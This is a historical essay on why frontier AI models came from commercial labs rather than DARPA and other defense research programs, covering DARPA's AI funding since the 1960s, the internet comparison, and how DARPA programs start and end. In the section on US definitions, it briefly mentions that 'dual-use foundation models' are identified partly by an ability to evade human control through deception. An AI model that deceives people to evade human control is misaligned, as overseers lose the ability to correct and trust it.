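# Why frontier AI came out of commercial labs rather than defense research programs

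## What frontier AI is, what DARPA is, and what needs explaining

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence of the day, such as the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write, program, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. Private companies build nearly all of it. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) paid for much of the early AI research, mainly through a small office called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA. The department also paid for the network that grew into the internet. But as far as the public record shows, no defense agency has built a frontier model, and the department now buys its models from the companies that build them.

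### Models, training and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer qualifies.

Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with whatever a user types. Training sets the weights, which start out random. A computer runs a stretch of text through the model, which returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment). The computer then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a model that predicts text. Developers then train it further on conversations and on tasks whose answers they can check, so that it follows instructions.

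Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights on each token and need correspondingly fewer operations. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law-firm blog's summary of a scientific review, reports that the largest training runs likely passed 10^26 operations in 2025. One chip performing a million billion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many, so developers run tens of thousands of chips at once.

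Several of the leading developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate exactly how many operations went into training a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, relies on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch estimates the total from the chips a developer used and how heavily it used them, or calculates the number of operations from the model's design and training data. When it can do neither, it infers the total from the model's test scores.

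Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who has this file can run, copy or alter the model, so the developer has to decide who gets it. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025. Developers offered access to 45 of them through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without holding its weights. The next largest group had unrestricted open weights, which anyone may download, change and pass on.

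US officials have also used a narrower term, "dual-use foundation model". NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, identifies these models by dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model stays in the category even if its developer has added safeguards. The definition describes commercial products in terms one might expect for a weapons program.

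At the end of 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead frontier AI. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. According to Stanford HAI, industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, one came from a university working alone, and two were classed as "other". OpenAI produced 19, Google 12, the Chinese company Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven.

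These figures count releases, so they are a poor measure of how capable the models were. Alibaba's higher count does not mean its models were better than Anthropic's. Epoch AI also picks the models by hand, for technical advance, historical significance or citations. The data has no separate category for defense laboratories and would not include a secret model. Even so, only two models fall under "other", so a public defense program could have produced very few of the models counted.

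### An agency born of Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The launch meant that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads to the continental United States. Van Atta's *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* traces DARPA to this event, which convinced President Dwight Eisenhower and his advisers that the existing system of military research had failed to respond to the Soviet threat and that a new body had to stand outside it.

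The Department of Defense created DARPA by a directive of 7 February 1958, and Congress authorized the department's advanced projects five days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). The agency was originally called ARPA. "Defense" was added to its name in 1972, removed under President Clinton in 1993 and restored in 1996 on the orders of Congress. DARPA describes its founding purpose as a commitment that the United States would be "the initiator and not the victim of strategic technological surprises".

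ARPA's first assignments were space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. It soon lost the biggest of these. The space work went to the new civilian agency NASA, and about half of ARPA's staff left for NASA or for space programs in the military services. Some years later the Defense Department made ARPA hand its missile defense program to the Army, which dismayed some ARPA managers. Van Atta cites Herbert York, the agency's first chief scientist, who thought ARPA owed its later success to losing the space work, because it would never have worked on the internet if it had been occupied with rockets.

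DARPA is part of the Department of Defense but does not belong to any of the military services. The Army, Navy and Air Force buy equipment for their own people to use, and they start from a formal requirement that specifies in detail what a system must be able to do. DARPA does not have to start from such requirements, so it looks for capabilities that no service has asked for and accepts that many attempts will fail. DARPA says it concentrates on the research needed for a proof of concept, while partners lead the work of putting the result into use.

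DARPA has no laboratories. About 100 program managers design, fund and end its research programs, spending the money through contracts with outsiders. Companies performed 62 percent of its research in fiscal year 2020 and universities 18 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it is normal for private firms to do defense research. In fiscal 2021 DARPA had only 3.3 percent of the Defense Department's budget for research, development, testing and evaluation.

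### Buchanan's claim

Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, gave the puzzle its best-known form shortly after leaving office. In Ezra Klein's podcast interview of 4 March 2025, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Buchanan called AI "the first revolutionary technology that is not funded by the Department of Defense, basically". He listed nuclear weapons, space, the early internet, the early microprocessor, large-scale aviation, radar and GPS from the last hundred years or so, and traced them all to defense money.

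Buchanan granted to Klein that the private sector had invented the earlier technologies too, but said the difference was that the government had paid for that work. Its funding gave it an understanding of the technology and some power to shape its development. With AI, Buchanan argued, the government has neither by default.

A later version went further. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan called AI "probably the first one since the railroad" to come almost exclusively from the private sector. With nuclear and space technology, companies may have done the work, but the government was "cutting the check". (The railroad is an awkward benchmark, since Congress subsidized the first transcontinental line with land and bonds.)

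The claim is too broad as history. The Department of Defense did not exist until the late 1940s, so the atomic bomb, radar and early aviation belong to its predecessors and, in the case of radar, partly to other countries. The list is also selective, since it leaves out television, which changed the century as well. And the claim needs the qualifier "basically", because DARPA had been spending in the field since the 1960s. It is true, more narrowly, that the department did not pay for the development of the frontier models themselves or decide what they would be for. That is still a large departure from how the bomb, the spy satellite or GPS came about.

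### The internet as a comparison

The internet is the most useful comparison for AI because it is also a general-purpose computing technology and the Department of Defense was involved in it from the start. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, who helped build the internet, recount its origins in *A Brief History of the Internet* (1999). J. C. R. Licklider, who had been writing memos at MIT about a "Galactic Network" of linked computers, became the first head of DARPA's computer research in October 1962 and convinced his successors that the idea mattered. One of them, Lawrence Roberts, joined the agency in late 1966 and published a plan for the ARPANET the next year. DARPA requested bids for the network's switching computers in August 1968, and the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman won. The first message traveled from UCLA to the Stanford Research Institute on 29 October 1969, according to the logbook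 reproduced in DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020). By the end of the year, the network had four computers on it.

DARPA's more lasting contribution was the set of rules now known as TCP/IP, which lets different networks exchange data. By the early 1970s DARPA was backing networks that ran over telephone lines, radio and satellite, and they had no common way to communicate. Robert Kahn at DARPA and Vint Cerf at Stanford designed the protocols, and DARPA paid three teams to write working versions. The Department of Defense adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980, and all the machines on the ARPANET switched to it at once on 1 January 1983. The department also required TCP/IP in many of its purchases, and dozens of vendors built it into their products, although Leiner and colleagues recall that the department gave vendors little help in doing this well.

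Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, argues that this early start gave the state some control over the internet that it lacks over AI. The companies that rushed onto the internet in the 1990s built on publicly funded foundations, while AI companies built their own. Kim attributes the difference to timing. Private investors held back from networking until they could see a business in it, whereas the commercial promise of machine learning was visible early, and a few technology firms already had the data and engineers, and later the computing power, to pursue it.

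This seems right about the foundations, but the Department of Defense did not build the internet people now use. DARPA's internet work shrank markedly after 1985. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, spent $200 million between 1986 and 1995 on a national network whose backbone grew from six nodes to 21, while the internet as a whole passed 50,000 connected networks. Commercial email joined in 1989, other providers followed, and the foundation closed its backbone in 1995. Some of the ideas also came from outside DARPA's circle. Researchers at RAND and at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had worked on packet switching, which sends data in small independent pieces, without knowing of the parallel work at MIT.

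Even for the internet, the showcase example, defense money paid for a prototype and a standard, while others paid for most of the growth. That was enough to matter for decades, because each new network had good reason to be compatible with existing ones. Frontier AI has no equivalent of TCP/IP, no layer that a defense agency designed and that every company had to build on.

### What "leading" can mean

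The comparison also shows why it is not very useful to ask whether defense agencies "led" in a technology without specifying the role. An agency can fund the ideas, build the large system that uses them, or buy the finished product. These roles require different budgets and skills, and an agency that succeeds at one may not succeed at another.

Defense agencies paid for many of the ideas in AI. Van Atta points out that Licklider's vision in the early 1960s already included intelligent systems, along with networks and interactive computers. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that when defense and intelligence officials are pressed to adopt the new models, they tend to reply that they have done AI for a long time and funded a lot of research in the 1980s. That is true, but the work did not give them a frontier model.

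Defense research programs built little of frontier AI. Companies carried out the training runs that used the most compute in Stanford HAI's data, and those runs involved sums and staff of a kind that DARPA's programs do not handle.

The Pentagon does, however, buy from AI companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calculated that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work by nine notable AI firms, with much higher contract ceilings. That total covers all of those firms' defense work, so only part of it is for frontier models. Still, it is more than DARPA's entire budget for fiscal 2024, which DARPA gives as $4.1 billion.

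Buchanan worries that a country can build the best models and get little military benefit from them. The example in the ChinaTalk interview is the tank. Britain and France invented it late in the First World War without quite knowing how to use it, and Germany used it for its blitzkrieg across Europe early in the Second. Buchanan wanted to know how quickly soldiers and analysts have a new model from Google or Anthropic running on classified systems after its release.

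## What defense agencies paid for in AI from the 1960s to 2020

AI research began with private money. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of work on machine intelligence. The foundation gave $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), and the companies that took part paid their own employees. IBM seemed the natural company to fund the work that followed, but it became less interested, and an internal report from about 1960 argued against broad support for AI.

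By the late 1950s the armed forces were paying for some AI research. The Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, funded nearly all of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in formal logic. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 when a military-funded electronics laboratory offered them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". AI research remained small until DARPA began funding it.

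### Licklider's office and Project MAC

Licklider, as head of DARPA's computing office, argued that AI was central to the agency's mission because advanced command-and-control systems would depend on it. This military rationale was broad enough to cover theorem proving, language, vision and robots. For the first 10 to 15 years, the leading researchers could work much as they liked, without an application in mind.

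DARPA set loose terms for its early AI funding. Project MAC, which began at MIT in 1963, worked mainly on time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. About a third of its $2.3 million annual budget, roughly $770,000, went to AI, with few specific objectives. DARPA also built up groups at the future Carnegie Mellon University, at Stanford and at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon later said that support of this kind "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

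Some of the technical results lasted. SRI's robot Shakey led to a planning method that stayed in use after the robot was retired. McCarthy's programming language Lisp, begun in 1958 with help from IBM, managed a computer's memory automatically, and Java and many other languages later adopted the idea. But the larger result was the PhDs trained at the funded universities, who started AI groups elsewhere or took the methods into companies.

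The National Research Council credits DARPA with most of the American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. The Council relied partly on interviews with the heads of AI research centers, who had reason to be grateful to DARPA, but its budget figures for the 1980s also support this conclusion. In 1984, DARPA paid about $78 million of the $106 million that the federal government spent on AI research.

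### The Mansfield Amendment

Defense funding for AI came with stricter conditions from 1969. That year Lawrence Roberts, the new head of the computing office, gave AI its own line in the budget, so someone had to justify it each year to the Defense Department and Congress. In November, as the Vietnam War made military funding on campus unpopular, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the department's basic research to work of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions.

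After this law, military support for some kinds of basic research fell quickly, and several of the department's basic computer science programs moved to the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF). In AI, however, the National Research Council found that the flow of DARPA money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much". Demands for interim reports and tangible results did grow.

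Robotics lost funding, which hurt SRI, but this came after a separate setback. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a skeptical survey of AI for Britain's research council, and the Pentagon set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions. Participants disagree about what effect this had. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said of Lighthill's report that "it didn't affect this country".

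Defense agencies still supplied 73 percent of federal money for basic AI research in 1984, 15 years after the amendment passed, so it did not drive the Pentagon out of the field. But it changed how researchers had to describe and defend their work, and it probably pushed some of them toward applications.

### Speech understanding and the turn to statistics

Two years after the amendment, Roberts started a program to make computers understand continuous speech. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had advised against it, and its chairman, a Bell Laboratories researcher, thought the task impossible. Roberts wanted a 10,000-word vocabulary that worked for any speaker, but an advisory board that included Newell and Licklider persuaded him to accept 1,000 words on a restricted subject. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) lists the other goals: errors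 of meaning in under 10 percent of cases, about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech, and a working system within five years.

DARPA committed $3 million a year. Carnegie Mellon's system Harpy came closest to the goals and by most accounts beat them, though with only five speakers and a narrow set of possible sentences. But nobody had settled in advance how to run the tests. Some DARPA managers concluded that the program had failed, and the agency dropped the five-year sequel Roberts had planned. Licklider thought the project had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device".

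Its most important result came from a side project. Most teams tried to give the computer knowledge of grammar and of the subject under discussion. James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, treated speech as a problem in probability instead. Suppose a speaker has a message M in mind and produces a sound S. The computer has to find the M that is most probable given S. By Bayes' theorem this is the M that makes

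P(S | M) × P(M)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability of the sound if that was the message, and the second is the probability of anyone saying it at all. If a sound fits "eight o'clock" and "ate o'clock" equally well, the second factor decides.

Baker's system, Dragon, computed these probabilities with a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a chain of steps that the computer cannot observe directly. Each step has some probability of leading to each possible next step and of producing a given stretch of sound. The computer estimates these probabilities from recordings, then uses a shortcut to find the most likely chain without trying every one. Harpy adopted this approach. According to the National Research Council, credit for introducing the mathematics has gone to two researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-supported think tank.

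After the DARPA program closed, companies continued the work. James Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on the method with him, joined IBM, where their program took about an hour to decode one sentence. They then moved to an Exxon subsidiary, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. IBM also paid for Frederick Jelinek's group to develop models that estimate the probability of the next word from the few words before it. Developers now train frontier models on a larger version of that task.

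DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, having learned from the quarrel over Harpy. Managers and researchers now agreed on the tests beforehand, and every year the agency and the National Bureau of Standards ran all the systems on the same material. AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory also took part. Good methods spread quickly as a result, although critics complained that everyone ended up trying the same things. Shared tests became a normal part of AI research, and they may be as valuable as any single technique DARPA funded.

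### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, its most ambitious AI program yet, and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. Japan had just begun a national project to build intelligent computers, which U.S. officials saw as a challenge. DARPA promised the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, the Army a self-driving land vehicle and the Navy a battle management system.

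Federal spending on AI research was large for the field, rising from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Comparing the totals with and without Strategic Computing puts the program's AI spending at about $435 million over those five years. DARPA budgeted all of the program's AI money as applied research. About 60 percent of the program's funds went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 prime contractors in software or AI were established defense firms.

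Much of the AI work relied on expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion" and use separate software to work out which rules apply. The approach had done well in narrow fields. DENDRAL, a Stanford project that DARPA helped fund, worked out the likely structure of organic molecules, and its successor MYCIN helped doctors diagnose blood infections. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes DARPA's next step as a search for the "generic expert system", one framework for many subjects.

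DARPA's largest AI investment of the 1980s went mostly into expert systems, a line of research that frontier models do not use. The effort failed because of a weakness in the method. People had to write the rules, and a small change in knowledge or practice could leave a system out of date. McCarthy called such systems "brittle". Somebody had to notice each new case and write another rule for it, whereas a program that learns from examples, as frontier models do, can take in a new case by adjusting its numbers.

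Strategic Computing faded over several years. Contractors missed their high-profile milestones, either because the AI did not work or because they could not fit it into larger systems. Cheaper workstations from Sun Microsystems destroyed the market for the special computers that many expert systems ran on. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987, thought the agency should "surf" on promising technologies rather than "dog paddle". He did not think AI was the next wave, and he made deep cuts to it. The program's emphasis moved to fast computers for other purposes, such as weather modeling, and by 1993 it had disappeared as a separate program.

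DARPA's spending on AI produced some useful results. Its autonomous land vehicle met some of its navigation goals, and later work on driverless cars drew on it. A scheduling program called DART helped move troops and supplies for the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991. A former DARPA director reportedly said that DART had justified the agency's entire investment in AI, but the source is a paraphrase in a report by the AI researchers' own association.

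Opinion about the program as a whole remains divided. Roland and Shiman found that even its veterans disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew support before they finished it. DARPA's computing chief at the time reasoned that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it.

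### Neural networks in and out of favor

Neural networks, the method that led to frontier models, had much less steady support. They consist of simple units joined by weighted connections. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell devised a learning rule for networks with a single layer of weights. Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT then argued in their book *Perceptrons* that such networks could do very little, and nobody yet had a good way to train larger ones. Federal funding for neural networks dried up for about 15 years. During that time DARPA paid for rule-based AI at several universities, including MIT.

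Interest in neural networks returned in 1986 with back-propagation. The computer compares a network's output with the right answer, works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and then changes each weight slightly to reduce it. DARPA quickly responded by funding a study at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1987. It started a two-year exploratory program in 1988 and later extended it to eight years. According to Alspector and Dietterich, neural networks showed "clear superiority" in tests on speech, on sonar signals and on picking out military targets.

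The program also paid for custom chips, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that the chips were soon out of date. Some of the program's theoretical work helped produce support vector machines, a rival method with firmer mathematical guarantees, which then displaced neural networks for more than a decade. DARPA's funding fell again. Meanwhile, a group at AT&T built the best-known neural network of the 1990s, a five-layer design that read handwritten characters.

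It is hard to fault DARPA for this, even though it looks like a missed chance from the 2020s. Neural networks in the early 1990s seldom had more than two layers of weights because computers could not yet train deeper ones. Dan Hammerstrom, who designed neural network chips in those years, points out in a contribution to Alspector and Dietterich that processors and memories have since become thousands of times faster. Another ten years of steady grants would have kept more researchers in the field, but they would still have had to wait for better hardware.

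### Siri and the language programs

In 2003 DARPA began a program called Personal Assistant that Learns. It aimed to build software that would help an office worker with email, documents, schedules and meetings, and improve by watching the worker. SRI led one large team and Carnegie Mellon led another.

The hard part was getting separately built components to learn from each other. SRI's system, CALO, had one component that sorted email by project and another that sorted documents. If a user filed a message under a project, CALO treated the attached files as examples of that project too. When the document sorter then changed its prediction for another file, CALO used the new prediction to help classify the message that file had come with. The Army put CALO's ability to learn routine procedures into one of its command-post systems, so that staff could teach it tasks such as preparing the morning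 briefing.

CALO's best-known result is Siri. SRI spun out a company of that name, whose founders included some of the CALO researchers, and Apple made its product the iPhone's voice assistant. The founders had wanted users to teach Siri new procedures, but the released version did less and did it more reliably. Alspector and Dietterich call Siri the prime example of DARPA's part in today's technology, though they wrote with DARPA's support and Dietterich had published on CALO's methods, which may have biased their judgment. Siri did bring defense research to millions of people, but it is weaker evidence that such research led to frontier AI, because CALO joined many separately engineered parts, while a frontier model relies mostly on one large network.

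Military interest in language technology began long before Siri and continued alongside it. DARPA awarded Dragon Systems a contract for machine-assisted translation in 1991, and later that decade it supplied devices for use in Bosnia that translated spoken English phrases into Serbo-Croatian or Russian. After the September 11 attacks, a program to uncover terrorist networks funded methods that combined logic with probability to predict missing links between people, places and organizations. Researchers later used these methods to build databases of facts from news stories and web pages.

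DARPA kept issuing new calls for proposals, including *BAA 09-03 Machine Reading* (2008) and *Deep Exploration and Filtering of Text (DEFT)* (2012). According to DARPA's list, one speech program, RATS, had contracts worth at least $3.8 million in fiscal 2010.

Defense funding kept language researchers at work through decades when few companies were interested. But DARPA funded transcription, translation and fact extraction as separate problems, each with its own contractors and tests, whereas a single frontier model can do all three.

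### The Deep Learning program

In April 2009 DARPA asked for proposals on what it called deep learning. The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* (2009) reprinted much of the call while making fun of it. The military problem was that drones were recording petabytes of video a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and human analysts were expensive to train, got tired and lost concentration.

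In the call, DARPA criticized existing software as "shallow". A shallow system, such as a support vector machine or a two-layer network, needed a great many labeled pictures of horses and non-horses to learn to recognize a horse. To make it recognize cows, somebody had to label a new collection and start nearly from scratch. DARPA hypothesized that a system with many layers could learn most of what it needed from unlabeled pictures. Given enough of them, it would form general concepts such as "four-legged mammal" by itself, and would then need only a few labeled examples to tell a cow from a horse.

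At the time, researchers thought the way to learn features from images without human labels was to train one layer after another. The first layer learns to detect patterns that recur in the raw images, such as edges. The second detects recurring combinations of those patterns, such as corners, and higher layers detect larger parts and finally whole objects. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published the leading example of this approach, the deep belief network, in 2006, three years before DARPA's call. LeCun (2010) wrote in *Learning Deep Hierarchies of Visual Features* that "given features, we know how to train good classifiers", and that the next challenge was to learn the features.

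The sums were small. Wired (2010) reported that Yann LeCun and Rob Fergus of New York University had $2 million over four years, which is less per year than MIT's share of AI money under Project MAC in the 1960s, even before adjusting for inflation. DARPA's fiscal 2010 contract list includes $963,042 for the firm Net-Scale Technologies and $423,917 for Stanford under the program. Together, these two contracts equal about 0.7 percent of the $205.9 million that DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) listed for the agency's basic research that year.

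DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020) names five universities whose researchers led work under the program: Stanford, New York University, Montreal, Pennsylvania State and Berkeley. Much of their output was published research that anyone could use. One group built a model that learned features from small images without supervision and beat the best existing methods on them. Another wrote an algorithm that could analyze both photographs of scenes and English sentences, and the paper won an award at a leading machine learning conference in 2011. Others found ways to separate the different meanings of a word, detect when two sentences mean the same thing and judge whether a text is favorable or hostile.

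The clearest test of the original hypothesis took place at Google. Andrew Ng of Stanford worked with Google's Jeff Dean on a network with more than a billion connections, and in June 2012 Google showed what the network had learned from 10 million images taken at random from YouTube videos. A magazine article quoted on the blog Isegoria reports that one of the network's units had come to respond to cats without the system ever being told what a cat was. DARPA's call had predicted a very similar result, including the four-legged mammal, but Google had the computers and videos to test it.

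In the autumn of 2012, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, the main image recognition competition, by a huge margin. It was trained with plain back-propagation on graphics chips, using 1.2 million images that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. The field took up this approach, although DARPA had hoped to escape the need for so many labels. Alspector and Dietterich say that DARPA's investment "bore fruit" after this result, which is fair if it means that the funded researchers were ready to make use of it. The program did not produce the result itself, since Toronto is not on DARPA's list.

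DARPA's bet that models could learn mostly from unlabeled data was a good one, though it worked better for language than for images. Developers begin training a frontier model by having it predict the next word, which requires no labels because the text itself contains the answer. The layer-by-layer method of 2009 plays no real part in this training.

DARPA's history of its Deep Learning program gives no date or reason for the program's end. The agency's fiscal 2012 contract list has no entry for Deep Learning, which suggests that new money under that name had stopped after about two years, although contractors may still have been spending earlier awards. By 2020 DARPA's AI programs worked largely on the weaknesses of deep learning, such as its need for labeled data, its vulnerability to deliberate deception and its lack of explanations for its answers. These programs were part of a $2 billion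 campaign announced in 2018.

Several of the researchers moved to companies soon after the program. LeCun set up Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, and Fergus joined him there. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* describes a system from LeCun's team that could read simple stories and answer questions about them. Koray Kavukcuoglu, listed as a collaborator in LeCun's 2010 talk, became one of the leaders of Google DeepMind. DARPA did not necessarily fund everyone who worked with LeCun, so these careers may not all be returns on defense money.

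### How much credit other funders deserve

Back-propagation, AT&T's character reader and Hinton's deep belief network all came before DARPA's deep learning program, so the agency funded an idea that already had working examples and a small group of supporters. Nobody has published an account that divides the credit for deep learning among its funders, and a percentage would mean little.

Canadian funding had sustained much of that group. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is partly publicly funded, began supporting a network of researchers around Hinton in 2004. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal were both members. So by the time DARPA's contracts began, two of the five universities on its list already had leading researchers with Canadian backing, and the group that won in 2012 worked in Canada. Canadian funders probably deserve more credit than DARPA for the revival of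 neural networks between about 2004 and 2009.

The NSF's contribution is harder to isolate. After 1969, it took over some of the Pentagon's funding of basic computer science. Budget tables in the National Research Council's study show that civilian agencies, including the NSF, supplied 27 percent of federal money for basic AI research in 1984 and 41 percent in 1988. That was a substantial share of the general support for students and professors, but the tables do not show how much went to neural networks, which were then unfashionable.

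### What defense money did not supply

Defense agencies paid for a good part of the ideas behind frontier AI and for the training of many people who worked on it, but they did not supply the chips. Although DARPA had commissioned special processors for neural networks around 1990, the chips that made deep networks practical came from the video game industry. Defense Media Network says the recent progress came about "largely because teenagers were eager to play highly realistic video games". Graphics chips process long lists of numbers at once, which both drawing a picture and training a network require. Nvidia released powerful new graphics chips in 2009, and researchers soon found that they suited neural networks.

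Defense agencies also did not supply most of the training data. The images and text came largely from the internet, where people had posted them for their own reasons. DARPA's early networking research contributed distantly to this, but companies ran the search engines and video sites where much of the material accumulated. The military's petabytes of drone footage would have been a poor substitute because they contain very little of what people write and say.

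Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design that most frontier models use, in 2017. No program described here paid for one very large general-purpose model. DARPA's deep learning contracts ran to a few million dollars, divided among groups that each worked on a piece of the problem and published their results, which any company with enough computers could use.

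## How a DARPA program works and why it ends before large-scale building

DARPA's Deep Learning program was small and short, but its ending was normal, because DARPA gives every program an end date. DARPA's *Our Research*, an archived page from 2016, puts the average program length at three to five years and the number of active programs at roughly 250. Program managers come from universities, companies and government, also for three to five years, and DARPA prints their departure dates on their badges.

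An average DARPA program costs very roughly $13 million a year, or $40 million to $67 million over three to five years. In a presentation, DARPA (2020) put its annual budget at about $3.5 billion and its overhead at about 5 percent, and the estimate divides what remains after overhead among 250 programs. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because the program count is from 2016, the budget is from 2020, and programs differ enormously in size.

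### From a question to a contract

A program usually starts with a program manager who has an idea or was hired by a director to pursue one. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, by Cheney and Van Atta, describes a typical pattern based on nine cases. The Department of Defense tells the manager which new abilities would be useful, and researchers and contractors tell the manager what may be technically possible. The manager uses this information to plan a set of projects with aggressive goals, a fixed period and a budget. The head of the manager's office and then the director of DARPA must approve them.

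To get that approval, the manager should be able to answer a list of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up:

- What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What could go wrong?
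- What would the program cost?
- When would it be finished?
- Which "exams", midway and at the end, would show whether it has worked?

If an idea is too doubtful for a full program, DARPA can fund a "seedling", a small project that, in DARPA's words, moves a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

DARPA then invites bids through calls such as *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), which the agency's main computing office opened in June 2026 for one year. The office urges bidders to talk to a program manager before writing anything, then requires a short abstract. It judges abstracts first on the technical idea, then on the bidder's ability and last on cost. Only bidders it invites may send a full proposal. It can pay the winners through ordinary contracts, grants or other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules.

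Several teams normally work on the same problem, and DARPA tests them against targets it set in advance, as it did with speech recognition after 1984. It can drop the weaker teams before the program ends.

### Have Blue, from idea to handover

Cheney and Van Atta trace this whole sequence for Have Blue, the program behind the first stealth aircraft. By the early 1970s, air defenses had made it difficult to fly into Soviet airspace. In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official responsible for air warfare, described to Robert Moore of DARPA a combat aircraft that radar would hardly detect. Its shape and coatings would hide it, so it would need no escort planes to jam enemy radar. Around the same time Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research, complained in a memo about the lack of innovation and asked for radical ideas. Moore proposed Myers's aircraft.

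Moore gave the job to Ken Perko, a program manager newly recruited from the Air Force, who had worked on hard-to-detect drones. Perko asked aircraft companies for proposals. Most offered to make an aircraft slightly less visible to radar, but DARPA wanted an order-of-magnitude improvement. DARPA paid for small studies at Grumman, McDonnell Douglas and Northrop, then three larger ones. Lockheed, which DARPA had not invited, asked to take part without pay, and Heilmeier agreed.

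By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. DARPA's managers decided that only a flying aircraft would convince anyone, but Heilmeier refused to go ahead without Air Force support. The Air Force saw little value in a stealthy attack plane, which it expected to perform badly in other respects, and had other priorities, above all the fighter that became the F-16. Currie took the matter to General David Jones, the Air Force chief of staff. They agreed that the Air Force would back the program as long as the money did not come out of existing Air Force programs.

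Lockheed won the only contract for the next phase in 1976, and its test aircraft flew successfully in 1977. Currie's successor, William Perry, immediately had the Air Force start a weapon program, which skipped the usual prototype stage to save time. The first F-117A arrived in 1981, and the Air Force had deployed 59 by 1990.

DARPA's own part in this was a small experimental aircraft. The Air Force paid for the fleet, and it might never have done so if Currie had not gone to its most senior general. (Cheney and Van Atta warn that their cases lean toward programs DARPA likes to publicize, so the handover probably went better here than it usually does.)

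### Why a result needs a buyer

DARPA calls the handover "transition". In *The Connected Science Model for Innovation*, Bonvillian traces the difficulty of this step to the end of the Second World War, before the agency existed. During the war Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science chief, had tied research closely to development and production, most famously for radar and the atomic bomb. After the war Bush dismantled this system and argued that the government should pay for basic research. That left what people later called a "valley of death" between research and development, with nobody responsible for moving ideas from one to the other. Bonvillian regards DARPA as the major exception because it was designed to connect the two.

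Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, told a House subcommittee that the Pentagon's research organizations, including DARPA, had suffered from a "persistent lack of technology delivery to the warfighter". Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, blamed poor coordination and said that he now led a single structure that included DARPA and several other bodies. He was defending his own reorganization, so he had a reason to describe the old arrangement as broken.

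Better coordination would not change what DARPA has money for. The Department of Defense divides its research budget into stages, from basic research through prototypes and full development to improvements in equipment already in use. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a list of every research budget line, gives these figures for DARPA in millions of dollars:

| Stage | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (request) |
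|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 366 | 358 | 388 |
| Applied research | 1,520 | 2,083 | 2,099 |
| Advanced technology development | 2,254 | 2,219 | 2,439 |
| Management support | 269 | 129 | 113 |
| Total | 4,409 | 4,789 | 5,039 |

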